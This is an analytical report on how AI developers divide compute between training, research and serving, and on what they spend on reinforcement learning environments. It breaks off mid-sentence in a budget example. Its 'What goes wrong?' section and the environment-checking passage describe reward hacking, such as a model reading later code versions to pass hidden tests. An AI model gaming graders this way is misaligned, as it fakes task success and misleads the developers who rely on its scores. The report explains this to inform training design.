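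### Two ways to buy the same performance

Suppose a developer wants a model that solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems. It can train a large model that does this on the first try. It can also train a smaller model and either let it reason for longer or have it attempt each problem several times and keep an answer that passes a check. The smaller model takes less compute to train but more to run.

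Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, by training a small model on far more text than usual. The resulting model takes less compute to run than a larger model of the same quality.

Ege Erdil used this trade-off in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* to argue that developers should spend comparable amounts on both. Let $T$ be the cost of training a model, $I$ the cost of computing one answer, and $Q$ the number of answers the model will give. The argument assumes that performance stays the same as long as

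$$T^a \times I^b = \text{constant}$$

and that the developer wants to minimise the total cost, $T + Q \times I$.

If the developer raises $T$ by 1%, it can lower $I$ by about $a/b$ percent without changing performance. This adds 1% of $T$ to the bill and removes $a/b$ percent of $Q \times I$. The developer saves money by training more until the two amounts are equal, which happens when

$$\frac{T}{Q \times I} = \frac{a}{b}$$

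If the exponents are equal, the developer should therefore spend the same on training as on all the answers together. For example, suppose a model will give 10 billion answers, and doubling the training halves the cost of each one:

| Training | Cost per answer | All answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 1.6 cents | $160 million | $200 million |
| $80 million | 0.8 cents | $80 million | $160 million |
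| $160 million | 0.4 cents | $40 million | $200 million |

The middle plan is the cheapest. If doubling the training instead cut the cost per answer to a quarter ($a = 2b$), the cheapest plan from the same starting point would be to spend $80 million on training and $40 million on answers.

Having more customers raises the best amount to spend on both training and inference without changing the ratio between them. With equal exponents and 40 billion answers, the developer should spend $160 million on each. More training is worthwhile than at 10 billion answers because the saving on each answer applies to four times as many.

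#### How equal are the exponents?

Epoch AI's evidence comes from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated how far developers could push several versions of the trade. The last column below applies the formula to their figures, assuming that the exchange rate is constant over the whole range:

| Technique | Change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute | Training's best share |
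|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 16× | 5× | 37% |
| Searching ahead in games | 40× | 40× | 50% |
| Removing parameters after training | 10× | 10× | 50% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 67% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10× | 28× | 59% |

None of these would make it best to spend ten times as much on one use as on the other. But the formula can't predict an exact split, partly because moderate departures from the best ratio add little to the cost. With equal exponents, a 2:1 split costs only 6% more than an even one, while a 10:1 split costs 74% more.

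An early figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fits the prediction. He said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, when a typical large model was trained on about 10 trillion. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one. If the model trained on those 10 trillion tokens had also generated the 36 trillion, a year of inference would have taken 1.2 times as much compute as training.

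The article also gives reasons the argument could fail. Developers may run out of known ways to save on inference, which could then take up most of their compute. They also don't know future demand when they train a model. Compute usually gets cheaper over time, which favours inference because most of it happens later.

### Smaller models, trained for longer

Choosing a model's size is one part of this trade-off. In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. Their "Chinchilla" rule, named after one of their models, is to increase parameters and training tokens together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training.

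Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. They fixed the quality of the model, measured by how well it predicts text, and looked for the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ that minimise

$$6ND + 2ND_{\text{use}}$$

where $D_{\text{use}}$ is the number of tokens the model will process for users. Their formula for the prediction error is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

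in which $E$ is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other constants come from experiments. A smaller $N$ raises the second term, so the developer needs a larger $D$ to reach the same error.

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to run 2 trillion tokens of inference. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead saves 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 17% of the combined compute for training and inference. By these numbers, training's share of the compute rises from about half to two thirds.

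If the developer instead wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, it should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. That saves 28% of total compute and raises training's share from about a third to 57%. The best model size changes much less when demand is low. For example, the best replacement for a 7-billion-parameter model that will process only 100 billion tokens has 6 billion parameters.

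Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to check whether small models keep improving with so much data. The models had 150 million to 6 billion parameters, and the smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted only to ordinary amounts of data overestimated the benefit of the extra tokens, so the real savings may be smaller than in these examples.

*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) objects that a developer has to estimate a model's lifetime use before training it. Such estimates are difficult even over a few months, as OpenAI found when it underestimated its 2025 inference costs.

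Parameter counts are also an imperfect guide to running costs. According to *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters processes tokens faster than a newer one with 0.6 billion, because the arrangement of a model's layers affects its speed.

### What do reasoning models change?

Sardana and colleagues assumed that a model's size does not affect how much it is used. With reasoning models, the developer or the user can also decide how much compute each answer gets. A small model can then make up for its weakness by generating longer reasoning or making more attempts.

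If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.2$, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 20% to 89%. The gain across a whole test can be much smaller. If the model has a 40% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average on one attempt is also 20%, but ten attempts raise it only to about 50%.

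In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula. They gave every model the same inference budget of 140 billion FLOP per token served, enough for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or ten by a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted their formulas to 106 small models and eight simple tasks. The best models were much smaller and trained on far more data than they would be under the Chinchilla rule. This remained true after fine-tuning.

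The largest of these models had 901 million parameters, so applying the result to frontier models is a long extrapolation. The measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user benefits only if something can identify the correct attempt. Because the researchers set the training and inference budgets separately, the study shows what kind of model to train, not how to divide money between training and inference.

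*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) addresses the division more directly, using a simple mathematical model of learning. In the model, more training makes each extra attempt more productive until the remaining failures come from problems that are inherently unpredictable. The best policy is to put compute into training until that point and into attempts afterwards. Levi found similar behaviour in simulations and two small experiments, one of them in mathematics. If large models behave the same way, $a$ and $b$ change as training progresses, and a ratio that suits one model may not suit the next.

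Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to keep models small. A model generates rollouts during RL, so a model that takes more compute to run also takes more compute to train. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview, Brockman said that OpenAI used to focus on raw pre-training capability but now also considers the cost of RL and serving. It therefore doesn't necessarily make a model as large as it can. He added that better pre-training still makes every later stage easier.

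### Does this explain the balance between research and serving?

The parity argument is about the balance between compute for training a model and compute for using it, but the observed balance is between serving users and *all* research, most of which is not final training runs.

In 2024, OpenAI spent about four to six times as much on inference as on the final training runs matched to that year. Most of the cost of those runs was for GPT-4.5, which wasn't yet available to users.

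The argument can in principle cover all research. Experiments help developers find methods that make a smaller model as good as a larger one, so research also lowers the cost of answers. If $R$ is all R&D compute and performance depends on $R^a \times I^b$, the same calculation gives a best ratio of $a$ to $b$ between research and serving. But this version needs some doubtful assumptions:

- Research must improve performance at a steady rate. Nobody has measured $a$ for a whole research programme, and the evidence from Villalobos and Atkinson covers only particular techniques.
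- The research and the answers must belong together. Experiments done this year may improve models for several years, including models that serve many more people.
- The developer must be trying to reach a given quality as cheaply as possible. In reality, it is also trying to build something better than its competitors have.

The extended argument also implies that the best ratio shouldn't depend on the number of customers, which doesn't fit the evidence well. Research took a larger share at Z.ai and MiniMax, which had little revenue, than at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two smaller companies were probably investing for customers they hoped to win later. The rough balance at larger developers is therefore probably mostly a coincidence of their current size and funding, though the trade-off is still a good reason for them not to neglect either use.

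### How do developers choose in practice?

When customers are waiting, research compute costs a developer the revenue it could have earned by serving them. At a 70% margin after inference compute, moving a dollar of compute from serving to research means losing $3.33 in sales. If nobody is waiting, the developer can do research on chips it has already paid for at almost no extra cost.

Competition can justify research even when it reduces sales. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D, including pay, in the four months before it released GPT-5. GPT-5 and OpenAI's other products then earned about $2 billion of gross profit in the model's four months as the flagship. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably surpassed GPT-5 within three months. Counting four months of R&D is somewhat arbitrary, but the comparison shows why a developer can't just stop research and collect revenue from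 its current model.

Customer demand pushes developers to use more of their chips for inference. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* explains that the company added usage-based pricing so that what customers pay rises with the work done. A shortage of chips for inference can therefore directly limit sales.

In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman predicted that the world would never have enough compute to meet demand. He said only about 10 to 20 million people were using agents, compared with ChatGPT's billion users. Brockman has a reason to predict high demand, since OpenAI is raising huge sums to buy compute, but the company has repeatedly run short of it.

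#### Contracts and hardware

Developers can't quickly adjust their total compute to demand. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Kahn points out that its customers can leave at any time. Some contracts are more flexible. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 that the parties can cancel. According to Forlini, Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. This would probably make more of its costs fixed.

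If demand falls short of a fixed commitment, the obvious use for the spare chips is research, though a developer can also rent them out. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly looking for ways out of commitments that had proved too large (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

Some chips are easier to move between uses than others. A large pre-training run needs tens of thousands of chips joined by very fast connections, whereas a developer can serve users from smaller groups of chips in many places. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI still needs Nvidia's chips for its huge training computers and also uses them for much of its inference. OpenAI can move those chips between research and serving more easily than it can move Jalapeño, its own inference chip.

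Daily dips in demand also free some serving chips for research. Suppose a developer uses half its chips for serving, enough to meet peak demand, and average demand is 60% of the peak. Using all the spare hours for research would raise research's share of chip-hours from 50% to 70%. Rollouts and synthetic data suit these gaps because a developer can generate them in small batches, while a pre-training run needs the same chips for weeks. Developers don't appear to have published how much research they run in these hours. The real gain is probably smaller than in this example, since global services have customers in many time zones and need some chips in reserve.

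#### Limiting customers instead

A developer that runs short of compute can ration its products without cutting the compute it uses for research. OpenAI rationed its products in September 2026, after demand for GPT-6 Astra exceeded its capacity. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan, which allowed 20 times as much use as the $20 plan. Existing subscribers kept their access. OpenAI had also paused sign-ups in November 2023, when it had about a tenth of the computing capacity it had at the end of 2025.

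*OpenAI raivostutti maksavat asiakkaansa* (Pyyny, 2026) reported that the $200 plan returned later that month with half the usage allowance. *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) saw the new prices as a sign of the shortage and expected always-on assistants to be costly for OpenAI. OpenAI's head of product said the company was "pulling all the levers possible", which may have included moving research chips to serving, though OpenAI didn't say it had done this.

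### When has a developer moved chips between research and products?

The clearest case is from March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator that became very popular. Brockman later said the company had to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present". He did not say how many chips OpenAI moved or for how long.

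Some OpenAI researchers found it harder to get chips around the time of the company's "code red" at the end of 2025. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or granted too little to test their ideas. This is better evidence that compute moved within research than that it moved from research to products.

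In 2026 OpenAI also shut down its video product, Sora. Brockman told Kantrowitz that Sora's models required a separate line of development, which was hard to sustain with limited compute. He also told Stratechery that OpenAI had to concentrate on fewer areas because it was so short of compute. The company kept some of the Sora research for use in robotics.

Closing Sora probably freed only a modest amount of serving capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Sora 2 had cost roughly $250 million to run by December 2025, about 6% of what OpenAI spent on inference during GPT-5's four months. The estimate excludes the compute used to develop the Sora models, which OpenAI could also redirect.

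In these cases, OpenAI moved chips both toward and away from serving, but only the image launch is a confirmed transfer from research to serving. There is no equally clear public case at Anthropic. When demand jumped in 2026, Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute, so it didn't have to take as many chips from existing work.

### Will inference take over as revenue grows?

SiliconANGLE's *The $100B question* (2026) estimates that inference can reach 80% to 90% of a model's lifetime costs. For example, it puts the cost of GPT-4 at $150 million for training and $2.3 billion for two years of inference. The article gives no sources for these numbers.

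*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also argues that inference often far outweighs training for frontier models. It cites Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and a 65% share that Meta reported in 2022. Those figures predate today's reasoning models and large research fleets, so they are weak evidence of how a frontier developer divides its compute now.

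Including research also changes the GPT-4 example. If the final run was 10% of the R&D compute behind the model, all of that compute cost $1.5 billion, and inference's share falls from 94% to about 60%.

If developers spend a constant share of revenue on research and their margins don't change, the split between training and inference stays the same however large they become. The stronger reason to expect inference to dominate is that serving costs grow with the number of customers, while a model needs training only once, but this assumes that developers don't also increase their research budgets as they grow.

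A developer without outside funding can spend on research compute only what remains after serving, staff, other costs and profit. For every $100 of revenue, this gives:

| Serving compute | Staff, other costs and profit | Research compute | Research's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0 | $70 | 70% |
| $30 | $40 | $30 | 50% |
| $30 | $60 | $10 | 25% |
| $50 | $40 | $10 | 17% |

OpenAI's reported 33% margin in 2025 would have left at most $33 per $100 of revenue for research. OpenAI could spend at least as much on research as on serving only because investors covered the difference. With a higher margin in 2026, Anthropic could pay for much more research from its own revenue.

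So far, developers have spent much of the extra money on research. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in all of 2025, but the estimates show no clear fall in the share of its compute used for research. OpenAI also projects that about two thirds of its compute spending through 2030 will go to training.

Developers have a strong motive to automate AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", its plan to build AI that improves its own successors. If agents can turn compute directly into better models, each dollar of research compute becomes more valuable. A developer might then keep buying research compute long after it had more than its human researchers could put to good use.

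Research will probably keep a large share of compute for the next few years, while margins are high and investors are willing to wait for profits. Inference could take the larger share if price competition pushed margins well below 50%, or if shareholders demanded profits before research slowed. Anthropic is not yet under much financial pressure to shift compute from research to inference because, by Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

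## What do developers spend on reinforcement learning environments?

OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on human experts and reinforcement learning (RL) environments in 2025, and Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year starting September 2025. Each amount is roughly a tenth of what the company probably spent on R&D compute over the same period. Neither company has published what it spent on environments. Suppliers' revenue rose steeply in 2026, but most of the revenue figures also include other kinds of training data.

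### The parts of an environment

Suppose an online shop's software applies a discount code twice when a customer changes the delivery address. To turn this bug into an RL environment, a supplier copies the software's code as it was just before a programmer fixed the bug. The supplier packs the copy into a container, a bundle that also holds the operating system and other software the shop needs, so that every rollout begins from the same state.

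The model gets written instructions that describe the fault much as a customer-service team might report it, without naming the cause. It also gets tools to search and edit files, run commands and start the program.

Hidden tests grade the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers for a 2026 Epoch AI article, describe two common kinds for coding tasks. Some tests, such as one that changes the address and checks the total, fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. Others already pass and should keep passing, so the model can't pass them all by disabling discounts altogether.

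The supplier then has to check the task itself. The tests should fail on the untouched code and pass on the programmer's real fix. The model also shouldn't be able to pass by a trick, for example by finding the fix on the web or in a later version of the code stored in the repository's history. The supplier can delete the later versions and block internet access.

A correct fix can also fail if a hidden test calls a function by a name that the instructions never mention and the fix uses a different one. Experts can find such faults through a "blind solve", in which they attempt the task without seeing the answer.

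Finally, the task has to be hard but possible, so that a group of rollouts contains both passes and failures. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts but only 28% in 16, the group size in Xiaomi's run. A developer that makes few attempts at each task may therefore get little from a hard task that would be useful to one that makes many.

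#### Labour and compute

Experts work mainly on the instructions, the tests and the blind solve, while engineers build the starting state and the tools. Office tasks often need more specialised experts than bug fixes do. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a task in which a model must revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The deal terms change partway through, so the model must work out which instructions are the latest. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, had deal professionals write and review this task and 87 others for a benchmark.

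Trial attempts use most of the compute needed to make a task. If a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens each at 3% utilisation, the attempts take about 12 chip-hours and cost $25. Ten rounds of corrections would bring the compute cost to $250, while two days of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $1,600. On these assumptions, making a task costs much more in labour than in compute.

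### Prices and contracts

Barber and Denain's interviews are the best public source on prices, although some of the people they spoke to sell environments:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract | $300,000–$500,000 in one account; often $1 million or more per quarter in another |

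The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, which reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. Three hundred would have cost about $6 million, less than 1% of a $1 billion budget. Most of the money must go to tasks, experts and more elaborate environments.

Task prices are roughly in line with experts' pay. About 20% of the contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI, earned more than $90 an hour, according to the news site ForkLog. If a supplier passes two thirds of the price on to its experts, a $200 task pays for about an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, and a $2,000 task pays for about 15 hours. Some experts are paid far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys. At $400 an hour, a $2,000 task would pay for just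 over three hours.

The price of a task doesn't always include the environment. A copy of an office program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one. If a developer pays $300,000 for a copy of Slack and uses it for 300 tasks that cost $1,000 each, the copy doubles the cost per task to $2,000.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale. A supplier that could otherwise sell the same task to four or five developers would need to charge about that much. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, says four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers, so such repeat sales are plausible. A developer that insists on exclusivity gets far fewer tasks for its money, but its competitors can't train on them.

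Besides RL, a developer can use an environment to turn successful attempts into examples for supervised fine-tuning, or keep its tasks as a benchmark. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for RL outnumbered those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A founder said that developers behind the frontier were more interested in fine-tuning examples, because large-scale RL is difficult to set up. Suppliers often don't know which use a customer intends.

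### Who builds environments?

Developers build some environments themselves. This avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps training priorities secret. It also makes sense in fields such as AI research, where the developer's own staff are the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. Developers would record much of the cost as staff pay, so payments to suppliers understate the total cost of environments.

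Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the complexity of the work was pushing developers toward outside suppliers, according to Shafaq News. Her firm stands to gain from such a shift because it led a $43 million investment in Deeptune, which makes these environments.

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies specialising in reinforcement learning environments by January 2026. One of them, Mechanize, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay for better tasks, a conclusion that favours its own products. Another company, Fleet, makes copies of popular office software. Its annualised revenue grew from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million the following spring, according to a person who spoke to The Information. Fleet calculates that figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it had earned about $15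 million in the quarter. A few large contracts could account for most of that.

Some of the buyers' employees also have a financial interest in the suppliers. Individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in Halluminate, according to Wu. Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026) reports that insiders from the same three companies backed Bespoke Labs. These investors may know better than most which environments are useful, but their investments aren't independent evidence of demand.

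Data-labelling companies such as Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake used to sell mainly human-written answers and ratings. They now sell environments too, and their main advantage is that they can quickly assign many people to a project. Scale AI, another data-labelling company, said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments. In July, Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, as Riley reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026).

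Using an outside supplier has its own risks. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of Mercor's finances.

Companies that make office software are another possible source of environments, because they know their own products best. Anthropic has worked with Benchling on biology workflows, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, but the terms aren't public.

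#### Can models write the tasks?

A developer with a small budget has a strong reason to automate the production of tasks and environments. If each of the roughly 47,000 groups of rollouts in Xiaomi's run had needed a new $200 task, the tasks would have cost $9.4 million, more than three times what the company spent on the run itself. Automated production can be much cheaper. All the tasks and environments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* cost about $10,000 to make, the price of five tasks at the top of the usual range.

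One way to create a coding task is to have a model insert a bug into working software. The program's existing tests can then check whether a fix works, and the original code is a known solution. Grading is harder for tasks without a clear right answer, such as revising a contract, where experts may have to decide what counts as good work.

Suppliers already use models heavily. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The salary figure probably excludes its contractors, who receive about two thirds of its revenue. Contractors may also use models without permission, so a customer could pay an expert's rate for a task that a model wrote. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors didn't do this.

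### How large are the total budgets?

The best-known figure is for planned spending. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The Information also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were teaching models to use office software such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Cerner's health-records programs. At usual prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

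Anthropic may have found it hard to buy that many good environments. Even 35 companies as large as Fleet was in spring 2026 would together have sold only about $2 billion a year to all their customers, and most of the specialists were probably smaller. Anthropic could also have bought environments from data-labelling companies or had its own staff build them.

No figure for spending on environments seems to have emerged from Anthropic's registration statement in October 2026, but press reports about the filing allow a loose upper limit. If the $9.7 billion that Herrera and Kahn reported was Anthropic's whole R&D expense for the first half of 2026, and at least $6 billion of it was compute, then at most $3.7 billion was left for everything else, including researchers' pay, environments and other data.

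ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and reinforcement learning environments combined, and expected the amount to reach $8 billion by 2030.

Suppliers' accounts are better evidence of actual spending. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large general-purpose models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Those developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore paid Mercor about $560 million in six months. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October. These amounts cover all of Mercor's work, and the share for environments is unknown.

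Mercor is also trying to sell more to companies other than AI developers. When it raised $750 million in November, its chief executive wrote that businesses were adopting the services it had built for AI developers (Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). He was addressing potential customers, but Mercor has also told investors that it expects developers of general-purpose models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

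Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Some of that money pays for environments, but again there is no separate figure for them.

Suppliers' purchases are another sign of expected demand. The supplier micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in 12 months on company data for training agents, using money from Citi and Hercules, according to Constantin's *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (2026). Micro1 evidently expects to sell what it makes from the data for more than that, but its plan doesn't show that customers have agreed to buy it.

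#### Compared with R&D compute

The plans can be compared with what the same two developers spent, or expected to spend, on R&D compute:

| Developer and period | Environments and related spending | R&D compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1 billion planned, including experts | $8.3–13.7 billion | 7–12% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $1.5 billion, including experts, if spending grows steadily to $8 billion in 2030 | $19–32 billion | 5–8% |
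| Anthropic, October 2025–September 2026 | $1 billion discussed | $10–15 billion | 7–10% |

OpenAI's range for 2026 is wide because the projections differ. Barber and Denain cite about $19 billion for R&D compute, while The Decoder reports a plan to spend $32 billion on training. If OpenAI's spending on experts and environments grew steadily to $8 billion, it would total about $21 billion from 2026 to 2030. That would be about 5% of the nearly $440 billion the company later projected for training over the same period.

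Such plans go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's ratio of environment spending to R&D compute spending shows. In September 2025, $1 billion was about a quarter of the company's R&D compute spending for that year. Its compute budget then grew so fast that $1 billion became less than a tenth of R&D compute spending over the next 12 months. If Anthropic also raised its environment spending to $2 billion, the ratio would be 13% to 19%.

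Mercor's sales suggest a similar scale. If 91% of its revenue still came from model developers in October, they were paying it about $2.7 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were probably spending $50 billion to $60 billion a year on R&D compute, so Mercor's sales to all model developers equaled about 5% of that. Counting other suppliers and in-house work would raise the share, while excluding data unrelated to environments would lower it. The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to a fifth, but developers almost certainly spend much less on environments than on R&D compute.

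### What goes wrong?

The most common worry in Barber and Denain's interviews with people in the industry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by opening a later version of the code. The interviewees did not measure how often this happens. They treated it as a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

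Even a rare trick can spoil training. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 5% of attempts and, in another 1%, uses a trick that always passes the grader. About one in six passing attempts will then be cheating, and training will reinforce the trick along with the honest solutions. Finding such loopholes may take many rounds of testing, because a model in training makes far more attempts than the people who wrote the grader.

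A grader can also be too crude. Many solutions to a coding task may pass the tests, including some that would make the software harder to maintain. If they all get the same score, training won't favor the better ones. A second model can compare the passing solutions, as in Xiaomi's run, but it can also make mistakes.

Copies of websites often have bugs that the originals don't. One researcher said that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that suppliers let an AI model write the copy without checking it properly. If the date filter on a copied booking site doesn't work, the model may learn to scroll through every listing, which would waste time on the real site.

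Some tasks work as intended but teach little that carries over to other tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't improve other abilities as much, and another person thought demand for them might be shrinking. The evidence of narrow learning is firmer in agent training, where Alibaba found that examples from one agent framework helped little in another. One researcher recommended building tasks that share skills, so that progress on one helps with the next.

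Suppliers find it hard to increase production without making these problems worse. Founders said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. For one supplier, this was the main limit on revenue.

Good tasks also become less useful as models improve. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Wu estimates that Halluminate has to double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful, which would make them roughly three to four times as complex each year. He profits from selling the replacements, so the exact rate deserves some scepticism. SemiAnalysis describes website copies as a one-time purchase, but if Wu is even roughly right, developers will have to keep paying for new tasks to use with them.

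## When is a better environment worth its price?

A better reinforcement learning (RL) task is worth a higher price if it saves the developer more on compute than it adds to the price. This depends mostly on how much compute the developer uses on each task. If the developer spends $2,000 on compute per task, paying $1,000 for a task instead of $200 is worthwhile if the better task makes the compute at least 40% more productive. At roughly $55 per task, which is what Xiaomi spent in its 2026 run, the same price increase would be worthwhile only if the compute became more than 15 times as productive.

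In August 2025 Mechanize, which supplies environments, predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. It argued that saving money on tasks wastes the compute used to train on them.

A better environment can be worth its price because RL learns so little from each attempt. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, whereas RL can take thousands or millions of tokens to produce one score. If that score is wrong, all the compute used to produce it is wasted. Suppose 30% of $200 tasks are broken, and each task uses $2,000 of compute. If $400 of extra checking per task cuts the broken share to 5%, it saves an average of $500 of compute per task.

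Developers can limit this waste by dropping a task if every attempt in the first group fails. Tasks that allow reward hacking are harder to notice and do more damage.

### How much compute does a task use?

Mechanize estimated the compute cost of a task by multiplying the tokens in one attempt by the price per token and the number of attempts. At 500,000 tokens per attempt, $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, a task uses $480 of compute in one training run. Mechanize assumed that developers use each task five times across research and production runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

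The essay attributes its figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek's R1 training run, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16. The figure of 64 may come from the earlier DeepSeekMath, which used that number according to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025). Sixty-four is still a reasonable choice. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compared group sizes from 4 to 128 at the same total number of attempts and found that 64 was usually best, while 128 was best with a larger budget.

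The 500,000-token figure was a forecast. In mid-2025, Mechanize estimated that frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens and expected that average to grow fivefold in a year. Xiaomi's 2026 rollouts averaged only about 128,000 tokens.

The $15 was the price of output from xAI's Grok 4. Mechanize used it because a developer could sell the same compute to customers. The price includes a profit margin, which pushes the cost estimate up, but the estimate also leaves out parameter updates and grading, which made up 56% of the cost of Xiaomi's run.

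| Assumptions | Compute per task in one run |
|---|---|
| Mechanize's | $480 |
| 16 attempts instead of 64 | $120 |
| 128,000 tokens instead of 500,000 | $123 |
| Both changes | $31 |
| Both changes, with updates and grading added in Xiaomi's proportions | $70 |
| Xiaomi's reported spending, if the run lasted 30 steps | $55 |

The last two rows are close, so $15 per million tokens may be about right for rollouts even though it includes a profit margin, because generating rollouts uses chips inefficiently. A frontier model with more active parameters than Xiaomi's would cost more to train per token. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) separately estimates that a hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of compute, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

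Mechanize's $480 is therefore plausible for long tasks with many attempts, but probably too high for an average task. At five uses per task, Xiaomi's figure comes to about $277 per task, near the bottom of the usual $200 to $2,000 price range. Developers who pay those prices aren't obviously spending too little on tasks.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer plans an RL run with $100 million of compute and 50,000 tasks, or $2,000 of compute per task. The tasks would cost $10 million at $200 each, or $50 million at $1,000 each.

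The developer could instead spend the extra $40 million on compute and keep the cheap tasks. The better tasks are worth buying only if they do as much for the model as that extra compute would, so they must make the original $100 million at least 40% more productive. In general,

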